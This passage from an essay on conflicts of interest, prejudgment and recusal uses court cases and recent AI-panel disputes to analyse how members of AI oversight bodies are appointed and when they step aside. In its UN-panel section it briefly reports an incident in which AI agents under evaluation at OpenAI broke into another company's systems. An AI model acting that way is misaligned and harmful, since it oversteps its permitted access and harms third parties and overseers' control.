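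Critics of AI safety philanthropy make a looser version of this complaint. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* cites a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic, had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays for technology specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Under the *Caperton* test, it would matter whether the foundation had a personal stake in a particular decision those specialists were working on, and how much it controlled who got which job. A general hope that Washington will take AI risk seriously is a much weaker stake than the $50 million appeal in *Caperton*.

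### The ban on EPA grant holders

The American government once tried to disqualify scientists from advisory committees for holding research grants. On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a directive barring anyone with an EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees. Scientists already on a committee had to choose between the grant and the seat. The ban exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received grants. It did not cover scientists funded by the industries that the EPA regulates.

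Pruitt argued that scientists who depend on the EPA for money will hesitate to tell the agency it is wrong. He said members of just three committees had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years. The worry has some basis, since these committees review the science behind the agency's proposals, and a member whose grant is up for renewal has a reason not to annoy the people who will decide on it.

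Federal guidance from 2004 had reached the opposite conclusion. The White House budget office told agencies that a scientist who wins a grant in open, peer-reviewed competition can generally still give the agency independent advice on other projects. Such competition limits officials' power to reward a friendly adviser or punish a hostile one. It's also unclear which way the grants would bias anyone. Pruitt was loosening environmental rules, so a member who wanted to please the agency in 2017 had reason to favour weaker rules.

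The ban failed in the courts in 2020:

- In February, in a case brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had given no reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. The judge struck down the ban in April.
- In March, an appeals court in Boston revived a challenge by the Union of Concerned Scientists that a lower court had dismissed. It decided only that courts could review the directive.
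- In April, the appeals court in Washington ruled for Physicians for Social Responsibility. It found the directive arbitrary because the EPA had not dealt with the government's earlier view that grants of this kind did not compromise a member's advice.

The EPA announced in June that it would not appeal against the New York ruling. None of these courts ruled out the possibility that a grant from the agency could be a conflict of interest, and an agency that had evidence of a problem could presumably try again with a better explanation.

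AI oversight bodies will face the same question, because governments pay for much of the research on how to test and control AI models. Whether such a grant is a conflict depends on what the member is judging. If a professor with a grant from the licensing board helps decide whether a company's model is safe, the grant gives her no obvious reason to favour the company or its competitors. But she is in the position Pruitt described if she reviews the board's own testing methods or advises on whether to expand the programme that funds her. Standing aside from those reviews would resolve the conflict without requiring her to give up her seat.

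### The UN panel and its donors

The AI disputes of 2026 mostly concerned private donors. On 25 September, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the UN's scientific panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The UN later acknowledged "conflicts" on the panel.

That acknowledgement may mean less than it appears to. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl 2026), the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. Any such screening of 40 experts would turn up some conflicts, and acknowledging them doesn't mean admitting that they changed the panel's findings. But without published declarations, outsiders can't tell which members had conflicts or what they agreed to do about them.

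The panel has publicly named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticised the panel's preliminary report in July, objected that it gave no amounts, did not separate cash from help in kind, and said nothing about conditions. They proposed that donors pay into a common pool so that no government's money would be linked to a particular piece of work. They did not claim that any of the four funders had a stake in an AI company.

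The panel is known to have private as well as public funders, and the UN has conceded some conflicts. The claim that donors have influenced the panel's conclusions is an inference, and the panel's published work offers little support for it. Four days before the Byline Times article, the panel had issued a severe assessment of an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". This assessment did not serve any donor who wanted the panel to protect OpenAI, though it may have suited a donor with money in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

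The UN's *Panel Members* lists four members as employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. These jobs tie them to AI companies much more directly than a shared donor would. A Meta employee who assesses Meta's models is judging their own employer, whereas a professor whose donor once gave money to OpenAI has no such relationship with OpenAI.

### Yoshua Bengio's posts and LawZero's grant

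Besides his places on the UN and EU panels and his work as chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio advises the Canadian government. Kahl examined how these roles fit with British public money that went to organisations Bengio founded:

- In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The contract paid for researchers and writers to work on the safety report. The first reason given for choosing Mila was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's chair.
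- In July 2025 the government named Bengio to the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute runs the project.
- In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants. One went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded and now jointly leads, for a project under his direction.

That October a member of the House of Lords asked how much LawZero had been awarded, what part the advisory board played in funding decisions, what interests its members had declared, and what recusal arrangements had applied. By Kahl's account, the government answered that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the question about declarations and recusal. In reply to a separate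 question about the Mila contract, a minister said the law required the government to confirm that it had carried out a conflicts assessment, but not to publish the assessment.

The grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio himself. The selection process also looks demanding, since fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and that expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

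Advisers who are kept out of the selection may still have helped to write the criteria. The government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so members could have shaped it only if officials had consulted them beforehand. Nobody has shown that this happened, or that the criteria favoured LawZero. Kahl presents these as questions for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

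Bengio is also indirectly linked to the companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's £27 million fund, and Anthropic is another backer. LawZero, which he leads, has a grant from this fund, and he serves on two panels that have examined OpenAI's conduct. This could bias him only if the companies cared about LawZero's grant, the institute passed on their displeasure, and he minded losing the money. There is no evidence for any of these steps.

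Defenders of such appointments can reply that very few people have Bengio's standing, and that none of this was secret. The institute described LawZero as "founded by Yoshua Bengio" in its announcement. A different adviser would not necessarily have fewer ties, either. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the same advisory board included Zico Kolter, who was on the board of OpenAI.

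The links were public, which rebuts any charge of concealment but doesn't show the Lords whether anyone stood aside. The claim that suitable experts are scarce is only partly convincing. Kahl points out that when Britain appointed Bengio to chair the safety report, it cited his place on a UN advisory body as a credential. If every appointing body relies on the last one's choice, a field can appear to have fewer suitable experts than it does. Kahl proposes only that each institution check how an expert's other roles bear on the work it is giving them, not that a global supervisor oversee appointments.

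### Dependence, or a small field

Shared donors are common in AI safety because a handful of rich people and foundations have paid for much of the research. LawZero started in June 2025 with roughly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism of the UN panel's funding by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath the article that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders.

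A single link between a panel and a donor is weak evidence of biased selection. Suppose a donor funds one in 20 of the experts who might plausibly serve on a panel, and a government picks 40 of them by lot. The chance that at least one member has money from that donor is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The number of members with such links is more informative. The expected number is two, so if 12 of the 40 had money from that donor, somebody ought to explain how the panel was chosen.

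The size of the field can explain why panel members share a funder without anyone having packed the panel, but it doesn't make them less dependent on that funder. If one foundation paid the salaries of most AI safety researchers, finding them on every panel would be unsurprising, and they would all still have reason to worry about offending the foundation.

Two members of a panel assessing Anthropic might both have received grants from a donor who owns $200 million of Anthropic shares. One is a professor who got 4% of her laboratory's budget from the donor, in a single grant that ended last year. The other runs a small institute that gets 80% of its income from the donor, including the money for his salary. His grant comes up for renewal in March, a month after the panel is due to report, and the donor can withdraw the money at any time. A newspaper could accurately say that both have links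 to an Anthropic investor, but the professor has little to lose, so declaring the grant should be enough. The institute's director could lose his job, so he should stand aside from the assessment.

The share of a recipient's income that comes from one donor matters because it determines whether the recipient could manage without that donor. LawZero's British grant is worth about $930,000 at July 2025 exchange rates, around 3% of the money it started with, so losing it probably wouldn't close the organisation. Whether a grant can be renewed matters because people worry more about the next grant than the last one. Conditions can make even a small grant troubling, for instance if the donor must approve the research topics or can see the results before publication.

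The donor's stake in the decision may matter most. If the donor in the example owned no AI shares and had no opinion about Anthropic, the director would have little reason to fear losing the renewal over a harsh report. The stake need not be financial, as Pinochet's case showed. A foundation campaigning for the panel to condemn Anthropic wants a particular result, as Amnesty did, and a member who lives on its grants has reason to deliver it.

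If a body asks members only for the names of their donors, the professor and the director would give the same answer. The body could learn the amount, renewal date and conditions from the grant agreement, but not what the donor owns. The member may not know that either, so the body may have to ask the donor.

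## Opinions on general questions and the test of a closed mind

Even if the candidate for the licensing board sold her shares, gave up her grant and left the campaign group, a company applying for a licence could still object to the letter she signed. Courts seldom disqualify anyone for expressing that kind of opinion. Most people who know a subject well have opinions about its law, policy and general facts, so a rule against having them would exclude the people best able to do the job. Courts do intervene when an official is no longer open to changing their mind, but judges have disagreed about how to tell.

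### Justice Rehnquist refuses to step aside

In the early 1970s a group of Americans sued over the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity. While the case was in the lower courts, William Rehnquist, then a senior lawyer at the Justice Department, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the government's power to gather information. His account of the law contradicted the challengers' case. He then joined the Supreme Court, and in June 1972 he was one of five justices who ruled that the challengers had no standing to sue. The challengers asked him to disqualify himself. That October, in *Laird v. Tatum*, Rehnquist (1972) refused and gave his reasons, which no justice appeared to have done before.

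Much of his argument was historical. As a senator, Hugo Black had been a main author of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and he later sat on the case that upheld it. Felix Frankfurter had helped draft a law restricting court orders against unions, and as a justice he wrote the Court's opinion in a leading case about its scope. Charles Evans Hughes had hinted at doubts about a Supreme Court precedent in a book, and nine years later he wrote the opinion overruling it.

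Rehnquist also wrote that, because most justices are at least middle-aged when they join the Court, a completely blank mind on constitutional questions would show "lack of qualification, not lack of bias". Whether the public knows a new justice's opinions is largely a matter of chance, because a senator has to state them and a lawyer in private practice might not. Disqualifying only the justices who had stated their opinions would let colleagues who held the same opinions but had not stated them hear the case.

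His last, practical reason was that nobody can replace a Supreme Court justice who stands aside, so the Court may tie, which leaves the lower court's ruling in place without settling the law for the rest of the country. He therefore thought a justice's duty to sit when not disqualified was at least as strong as the duty to withdraw when disqualified.

The memorandum drew widespread criticism, and the episode was part of the reason Congress amended the disqualification law in 1974, according to Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process*. The amended law, now section 455, includes the reasonable-observer test and the rule about opinions a judge gave on the particular case in an earlier government job.

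Rehnquist's examples don't quite match his own situation. Black and Frankfurter had worked on laws that later reached the Court. Rehnquist had spoken for one side's lawyers on the subject of a lawsuit already under way, and had mentioned the lawsuit twice. One mention was only about a computer printout, and he had played no part in defending the case. But his vote decided it, since a tie would have let the challengers' appeals court victory stand. His general principle has lasted better than his application of it to himself, which he conceded fair-minded judges might disagree with.

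### Three meanings of impartiality

The Supreme Court relied on that principle thirty years later, in a case about judicial elections. Minnesota elects its judges, and its code of conduct prohibited candidates from announcing their views on disputed legal or political issues. Gregory Wersal, who ran for the state's supreme court, challenged the rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Republican Party of Minnesota et al. v. White* (2002) struck it down by five votes to four as a violation of free speech. Minnesota had defended the rule as a way to keep judges impartial, so Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion asked what that word meant and found three possibilities:

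- **No bias for or against a party.** The judge applies the law to this litigant in the same way as to any other.
- **No preconception about the law.** Each side has an equal chance of persuading the judge on the legal points.
- **Openness to persuasion.** The judge may have a preconception but will consider opposing arguments, so each side has at least some chance.

A member of an AI oversight body can fail one of these tests and pass the others. Suppose a member believes that developers should pay for outside testing before they release a model. She will probably vote against a company that argues otherwise, whichever company it is. She has a preconception but no bias against a party, and whether she is open to persuasion depends on how she responds to a good counterargument.

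The Court held that Minnesota's rule did little to prevent bias for or against the parties to a case, because it restricted speech about issues. It thought it neither possible nor desirable for judges to have no preconceptions, and pointed out that Minnesota's own constitution requires them to be "learned in the law". The Court said that openness to persuasion might be worth protecting, but found the rule a poor way to protect it, because a lawyer could state an opinion the day before becoming a candidate and repeat it after winning the election until a case on the subject was pending.

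*White* concerned what a state may stop candidates from saying. It did not decide when a judge must stand aside because of something they have said. Its definitions still help answer that question, because many complaints about a member's "bias" are complaints about a preconception.

### Commissioners who had already called a practice illegal

The Supreme Court had dealt with a much firmer preconception in 1948. Cement companies were using a pricing system in which they all quoted the same price in any given place. That price was the lowest total of a mill's base price plus rail freight from that mill, even if the cement came from somewhere else. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, studied the system and reported on it to Congress and the president. Its reports and its members' testimony showed that at least some members thought the system was illegal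 price-fixing.

In 1937 the FTC brought a case against the cement industry's trade association, the Cement Institute, and its 74 member companies. A year after testimony ended, one of the companies, Marquette, asked the entire commission to disqualify itself. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cement Institute et al* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that every commissioner had believed the industry's pricing system to be illegal, but still rejected Marquette's objection.

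The Court reasoned that the commissioners' minds were not necessarily "irrevocably closed". The companies had taken part in hearings that produced about 49,000 pages of testimony and 50,000 pages of exhibits, where they could try to show that the practice was lawful. The Court also noted that Congress had not provided for substitute commissioners. If all the commissioners had to withdraw, no one could have heard the complaint, and the industry would have escaped it because the FTC had done the research that Congress required. Under the same rule, experience would have become a handicap, because commissioners who had ruled on a practice could never have heard a second case about it.

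Marquette cited *Tumey*, the case of the mayor who earned $12 for a conviction. The Court replied that the mayor had a direct financial stake, whereas the commissioners had only expressed an opinion about whether certain conduct was legal, as judges do whenever they retry a case.

*Cement Institute* was an adjudication, so a general opinion need not disqualify an official even from a case against named companies. But the argument that no one else could hear the case is weaker if only one member of a board has spoken out and the rest can decide without her. A government setting up an AI board could weaken that argument further by appointing alternates.

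### Michael Pertschuk and children's television

American courts use a more permissive test for rulemaking, which comes from a dispute over television advertising. In April 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all advertising aimed at children too young to understand its purpose. It also proposed to ban advertisements to older children for the sugary foods worst for their teeth, and to require health or nutrition messages to balance advertisements for other sugary foods.

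The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been promoting action for months. In a speech in Boston in November 1977, he said that advertisers "seize on the child's trust and exploit it as a weakness". In a letter the next day, he said the speech was an attempt to lay the groundwork for "a fundamental assault" on television advertising to young children. He told the head of the Food and Drug Administration that "children's advertising is inherently unfair", although the FTC was about to open a proceeding on that question.

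Four trade associations asked him to stand aside. He refused, and the other commissioners supported him in a decision made without his participation. A federal district court then disqualified him, using a test for adjudication. The local appeals court had applied that test in 1970 to an earlier chairman's remarks about a school's pending case. It requires an official to withdraw if a disinterested observer might conclude that he had "in some measure" judged the facts and the law of a case before hearing it.

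The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). It held that an official must withdraw from this kind of rulemaking only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence of "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding".

Judge Tamm, who had also written the earlier opinion on adjudication, explained the difference partly by the kind of facts involved. Adjudication depends on who did what, when and why, while rulemaking depends on general facts, which lawyers call legislative facts, such as whether small children understand advertisements. Such facts mix observation with prediction and policy, and an official can hardly discuss a possible rule without assuming some of them.

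The FTC also had to take a tentative position, because the law required it to publish its reasons for a proposed rule before it heard objections. Judge Leventhal, who agreed with Tamm, wrote that a judge can start a case knowing nothing about it, but it would be absurd for an agency to put an industry through a rulemaking unless it already suspected an abuse.

Tamm's remaining reasons were political. Officials need to try out their ideas on the public, and the president and Senate choose them partly for their policies. Disqualifying officials for those policies would draw courts into political fights.

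The majority thought Pertschuk easily passed this test. His remarks were about children and advertisers in general, and he made them before the FTC formally proposed the rule. He had also told his Boston audience that the commission must be "rigorous and open-minded".

### The dissent

Judge MacKinnon objected that a closed mind is often "practically impossible to prove". He would have disqualified an official if it was more likely than not that substantial bias or prejudgment on a critical fact would keep the official from taking part fairly. A judge who thought there was a 60% chance of this would disqualify the official under MacKinnon's test, but not under the majority's.

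MacKinnon did not accept that the FTC was engaged in ordinary rulemaking, because Congress had given the parties a limited right to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts and required substantial evidence for the final rule. He thought these rights meant little if the official hearing the evidence had already decided. He also rejected Tamm's comparison between commissioners and members of Congress, who are free to prejudge issues. Voters can remove a biased member of Congress, the other 534 members can outvote one, and the president can veto the result. The FTC had only five members, and none of them were elected.

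MacKinnon would have disqualified Pertschuk even under the majority's test. Pertschuk had told Newsweek he was "committed to taking action", and MacKinnon read the call for open-mindedness as a warning to resist the industry.

MacKinnon's reading of the letters is more convincing than the majority's, which treated them as repeating the speech. "Inherently unfair" is hard to read as a working assumption. But Pertschuk was less fixed on what to do about the advertisements, which the rulemaking also had to settle. When a television interviewer asked whether he wanted to ban children's advertising altogether, he answered "not necessarily". He may have had a closed mind about the problem but not the remedy, and it is unclear under the majority's test whether that would disqualify him.

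An AI board would also have to decide which of its proceedings count as rulemaking. Tamm relied on a Supreme Court decision that treated an order on railway charges as rulemaking because it applied to every railway, although the dissenting justices warned that the order could devastate some of them. By that reasoning, a testing rule for all developers of the most advanced models is rulemaking even if there are only six. MacKinnon quoted the legal scholar Kenneth Davis, who saw a spectrum from facts about particular parties to general facts. With only six companies, a remark about "the industry's safety tests" is close to a remark about each of them.

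### How often challenges succeed

There appears to be no published count of how often challenges under the closed-mind test succeed. Success is unlikely because courts presume that officials act properly, and a challenger needs something close to an admission to overcome that presumption. Pertschuk's letters did not overcome it, so few speeches will.

Opponents of the children's advertising rule did better outside the courts, and the FTC never adopted it. In a lecture, Pertschuk (1981) recalled how much political damage a Washington Post editorial did by saying the proposal would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny".

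### Predisposition and predetermination

English law allows councillors to lean towards one answer before making a decision, which is called predisposition, but it does not allow predetermination. The government's explanatory notes to the Localism Act 2011 define predetermination as a closed mind that leaves someone "unable to apply their judgment fully and properly" to a decision. Courts have overturned councillors' decisions because of predetermination.

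The English courts were already fairly tolerant of councillors' opinions before the Act. According to Leeds City Council's *Draft briefing note on bias and predetermination*, the court in the leading case recognised that councillors work in a democratic setting, and required "clear pointers" before a court could find predetermination. But Dobson (2012), in *Taking a view*, recounts that many councillors complained that their lawyers were stopping them from speaking. He suggests that the Act may have been dealing with a problem that by then existed only in people's perceptions.

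Section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011* bars courts from finding a closed mind, or the appearance of one, "just because" a decision-maker previously did something that indicated a view on a relevant matter. A councillor who campaigned against a new road can therefore vote on it. The words "just because" still allow an objection if there is other evidence, such as that the councillor refused to read the report on the road before voting.

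The American test requires strong proof, of whatever kind, whereas under section 25 one kind of proof is not enough by itself. An objector with an old speech and modest further evidence might therefore do better in England. Section 25 also covers councillors' decisions about a single applicant, which American law would be more likely to treat as adjudication. It would not apply to a national AI board unless Parliament said so, but it would be easy to copy.

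Canada's leading case, *Old St. Boniface Residents Association Inc. v. Winnipeg (City) et al*, also involved a councillor. Residents opposed the rezoning of land for a development in Winnipeg. The councillor sat on the committee that heard their objections, and had earlier supported the development at a private meeting. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the residents' appeal in December 1990, with three judges dissenting.

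The Canadian test is whether the decision-maker is still open to persuasion. Objectors must show that he has actually prejudged the matter so completely that arguing against his view would be futile. Supporting a project does not prove this, but stating a final opinion that nothing could change would. The test is close to the American one in practice, though its wording is more useful to someone deciding whether to attend a hearing. It suits councillors, who have to deal with local controversies before they vote on them, but may be too lenient for an expert whose job does not require campaigning.

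### Four difficult members

Suppose the AI licensing board proposes a rule that every developer of advanced models must pay for an outside test before release. Four of its members have expressed views on such tests.

One board member spent two years campaigning for this rule. All three countries' tests allow her to help write it, and Justices Black and Frankfurter went further by judging cases about laws they had helped create. The board's published reasons should still have to include her answers to the strongest objections. If she belonged to a campaign group that takes part in the proceeding, that would be a separate problem, as it was for Lord Hoffmann.

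The minister appointed another member because that member was known to favour outside tests. That doesn't disqualify him either. Leventhal wrote that agency officials are expected, when appointed, to want to enforce the law vigorously, and Tamm thought that courts should respect the political choice behind an appointment. If the minister fills every seat with people who agree, the board lacks balance, but removing this one member for his opinion would not fix that. The argument from political choice applies only to policymaking seats. It would not justify choosing members of a scientific panel for the answers they are likely to give.

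A third member got her seat by promising the minister that she would vote for the rule. Unlike an opinion, a promise gives her a reason to support the rule even if the evidence changes her mind, because otherwise she would break her word to the person who may decide whether to reappoint her. In *White*, Scalia accepted that a promise might bind a judge in a way a stated opinion does not, although he called campaign promises "the least binding form of human commitment". Minnesota separately banned pledges by judicial candidates, but nobody had challenged that ban and the Court expressed no view on it.

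In a footnote to his memorandum, Rehnquist also distinguished sharply between what people say before their nomination and what they say as nominees. He thought it improper for a nominee to express more than very general views about the law, because doing so would suggest an attempt to win approval by announcing a decision in advance. According to a letter in the Reagan Library, a later nominee used the memorandum to avoid telling Senator Jesse Helms whether *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling, was a proper use of judicial power.

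The board member who made the promise should stand aside from the vote on outside tests. If she had promised the minister results on most of the board's work, she should not have the seat. Her promise is more like a relational tie than an opinion, so a body should not need to prove that her mind is closed.

The fourth member told an interviewer that no evidence could persuade him to vote for outside tests. He comes closest to failing all three countries' tests for a closed mind, but the body should first find out what he meant. He may believe that the government has no right to require a company to undergo outside tests. Test results could not refute that moral position, but he could still listen to an argument about rights. If he meant that he would ignore any argument or finding about outside tests, he should not take part in the rulemaking. He could keep his seat for the body's other work,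 unless he also refused to listen on most of that.

The candidate's letter is milder than his remark. In it, she told the public what she thought should happen to AI development, but she did not say that nothing could change her mind.

### Proving what is in someone's mind

The fourth member is easy to challenge because he said the words aloud. Most people with closed minds do not, and an official with good legal advice will promise in every speech to listen. The closed-mind test may therefore disqualify only people who speak recklessly. It also requires someone to judge what a person is thinking. Conflict-of-interest rules avoid this by looking at circumstances such as shareholdings, but no comparable circumstance shows that a mind is closed.

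Making the test stricter would not necessarily solve this. A rule that disqualified anyone who had expressed a firm opinion would be easy to apply, but it would keep people who held the same opinion and had never voiced it. Rehnquist made this point about justices, and it applies at least as much to AI experts, some of whom work for companies that discourage public comment. MacKinnon's test does not go that far, and its lower standard of proof would catch more biased officials. It would also give every company that faced an expensive rule a reason to search the old speeches of the officials who wrote it.

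Another reply is that courts can review a decision even if they can't tell whether the person who made it had a closed mind. The FTC's rule on children's advertising would have needed substantial evidence, and advertisers could have challenged it in court. An official who ignores strong objections will find it harder to write reasons that survive such a challenge. But a clever official can write good reasons for a decision made in advance, and courts may never review a scientific panel's report.

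A person's conduct can also show whether they are open to persuasion. Robert Jackson gave an opinion on a legal question as attorney general, then reversed it when he sat in a Supreme Court case that raised the same question. John Magill, the Westminster auditor, abandoned some of his provisional findings. Rehnquist mentioned Jackson's reversal but did not think it helped decide who should sit, because judges normally have to settle that before they know how they will vote.

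Unlike a court, the people who choose a board's members can ask a candidate what would change her mind. Someone who favours outside tests might answer that she would drop the idea if a trial showed that companies' own tests found the same faults. This would not prove that she was sincere, since she could have rehearsed the answer, but her colleagues could hold her to it if such a trial took place.

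## Statements about a particular company

The candidate's letter called for a halt to AI development and did not name any company. Suppose she had also told a newspaper that an imaginary developer, Acme, hides its failed safety tests, and the licensing board must now decide whether that is true. The closed-mind standard lets officials say a great deal about the rules they will write, but courts let them say much less about someone whose case they will decide.

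This is partly because the case depends on what a few people at Acme did, not on general facts about the industry, and Acme could lose its licence. A public accusation is also hard to take back, because a member who has called a company dishonest in print will look foolish if she later votes to clear it.

### The chairman and the charm school

Much of the American law on such remarks comes from cases about speeches by Paul Rand Dixon, who chaired the FTC in the 1960s. In one case, the FTC had accused a trade school in Washington, Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, of deceptive advertising, including falsely claiming that its courses would qualify students to be airline stewardesses. An FTC hearing examiner heard 52 witnesses over 16 days and dismissed the case. The agency's lawyers appealed to the commissioners, including Dixon.

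While the appeal was pending, Dixon gave a speech to newspaper publishers about advertisements they should hesitate to accept. Christine Wilson, a later FTC commissioner, quotes it in her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023). Dixon asked about advertisements for magic pimple lotion, for fortunes from growing mushrooms in the basement, and for "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". He did not name Cinderella. He then took part in the commissioners' decision to overturn the examiner's decision on some of the charges.

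In *Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit threw out the commission's order and sent the case back to be reconsidered without Chairman Paul Rand Dixon, who had alluded to it in a speech while it was pending. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might think an official had "in some measure" prejudged the case, a test that a district court later used against Michael Pertschuk. An objector can meet that test without showing that the official's mind was closed, or even that he had reached a decision. The court worried that a commissioner who has taken a public position may find it difficult or impossible to change it later, even if the record calls for a different conclusion.

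Dixon had done something similar in 1961. While the FTC had a case pending against the oil company Texaco, he told a meeting of petrol retailers that the agency was well aware of the practices that plagued them. "You know the companies," he said, and listed Texaco among them. He later said he had meant the cases already decided. The same court ruled in 1964 that he should not have taken part in the Texaco case, though the Supreme Court vacated that ruling on other grounds.

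These decisions are hard to reconcile with *Cement Institute*, which let commissioners judge companies whose pricing system they had already called illegal. The best explanation is probably that those commissioners had reported on a practice, as Congress required, before the case began. Dixon, by contrast, volunteered his remarks to an outside audience while particular companies were waiting for a decision.

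### Andy Wells and the telephone company

Canada's Supreme Court based its test mainly on timing. In 1985 Andy Wells, a former city councillor and vocal consumer advocate, joined the board that regulated utilities in Newfoundland. He announced that he intended to champion consumers there. An accounting firm working for the board then examined Newfoundland Telephone's costs, including executive pay, and the board called a public hearing.

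Before the hearing, Wells told the press that he wanted the company's "fat cats" to come in and justify their pensions in public. He thought shareholders, not customers, should pay for the extra benefits. When the hearing opened that December, the company asked for his removal from the panel. The board decided that it had no power to rule on its own members, so he stayed. He went on criticising the executives' pay in public during the hearing and while the board was deliberating. The board then refused to let the company charge its customers for an improved executive pension plan.

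The Supreme Court of Canada set that order aside in *Newfoundland Telephone Company Limited v. Board of Commissioners of Public Utilities* (1992). The Court did not object to appointing a consumer advocate, and it thought many boards would work better with members from different parts of society. It also tolerated the "fat cats" remark, because a utilities board makes policy and monitors companies as well as deciding disputes, so its members need wide freedom to comment during an investigation. At that stage the Court applied only the lenient test from *Old St. Boniface*. Wells had colourfully expressed an opinion that the benefits looked too generous, and the company could still have changed his mind.

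Once the matter reached a hearing, a stricter standard applied because the company was presenting its evidence to the people who would rule on it. They had to behave so that a reasonable person would not fear bias, and Wells did not meet that standard because he kept attacking the company. The Court held that the whole order was void because a tribunal that appears biased has denied the company a fair hearing, even if its decision is sensible.

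Drawing the line at the hearing seems a little artificial, since Wells presumably thought the same about the pensions before and after it opened. But a member who attacks a company halfway through its evidence is showing that he has made up his mind before hearing the rest. An AI board could adopt the Canadian rule quite easily. Its members could say during an investigation that a developer's tests looked inadequate, but would have to stop once the board scheduled a hearing.

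### Amazon, Facebook and Lina Khan

Dixon and Wells both spoke before the case ended, whereas Lina Khan, who became chair of the FTC in June 2021, had made her statements before joining the agency. As a law student she wrote a widely read article, published in 2017, arguing that competition law was failing to restrain Amazon. She later worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and for a congressional committee that investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

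Within a month of Khan taking office, Amazon and Facebook had both asked her to step aside from cases about them. Both had tactical reasons to want a prominent critic removed, whether or not their objections were sound. Khan had told the Senate that she had "none of the financial conflicts or personal ties" on which federal ethics law bases recusal, and that she would follow the evidence (testimony quoted by Senator Warren's office, 2021).

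The first ruling came in a lawsuit that accused Facebook of monopolising social networking. In August 2021 Khan was in the 3–2 majority that voted to file a revised version of the suit, and Facebook asked the court to dismiss it because she had taken part. Judge James Boasberg refused in January 2022. He reasoned that voting to bring a lawsuit made Khan more like a prosecutor than a judge, and that the law demands less neutrality from prosecutors. He found no sign of personal animosity towards Facebook beyond her views on competition law, and noted that the president had presumably chosen her partly for those views.

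That left open whether she could act as the judge. The FTC can also bring a case in its in-house court, where the commissioners hear the final appeal within the agency. It did this in August 2022 to stop Meta (formerly Facebook) from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. Euronews (2022) reported that Louis Virelli, a law professor who had correctly predicted that Facebook's first attempt to disqualify her would fail, thought the company had a stronger argument this time.

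Several of Khan's statements came close to the question in the new case:

- In November 2017 she signed a letter asking the FTC to prohibit mergers between Facebook and potential competitors or "other new and promising products and services".
- In a 2018 interview she said that if Facebook announced another acquisition, she hoped the FTC would "look at that very closely and block it".
- In December 2020 she wrote on Twitter that "FB is now following this playbook in the virtual reality space", and that enforcers should prevent a repeat.

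The FTC's ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, recommended that Khan withdraw from the Meta case. In a memo quoted in Brown (2023), *FTC Chair Lina Khan Ignored Ethics Official's Advice About Meta Case*, Pankey expressed "strong reservations" about Khan judging a company whose future acquisitions Khan had repeatedly asked the FTC to block. Pankey thought a reasonable person would question Khan's impartiality. But she also concluded that taking part would not in itself be an ethics violation, and left the choice to Khan, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023).

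Khan declined to recuse herself. According to a Bloomberg report reposted by Hot Air (2023), she had consulted the general counsel's office, where a lawyer saw no problem because she had never commented on the Within deal. Under the FTC's rules, the other three commissioners then decided without her, and two of them supported her. The FTC's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, issued in February 2023, argued that her statements concerned a social network with an established monopoly, while this case concerned competition among virtual-reality fitness apps. She had made the statements before she joined the FTC and before the deal existed, whereas Dixon had spoken as chairman about pending cases. Some of the statements were also positions she had taken as an advocate for her employer. The majority added that Meta was "effectively, a different acquiring company" since changing its name and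 strategy.

Wilson, who dissented, thought Khan had gone much further than Dixon, who never mentioned Cinderella by name. If Khan believed the FTC should block every Facebook acquisition, she had already said it should block this one. Wilson also compared passages of the congressional report Khan co-wrote with passages of the FTC's complaint to show that they covered the same facts.

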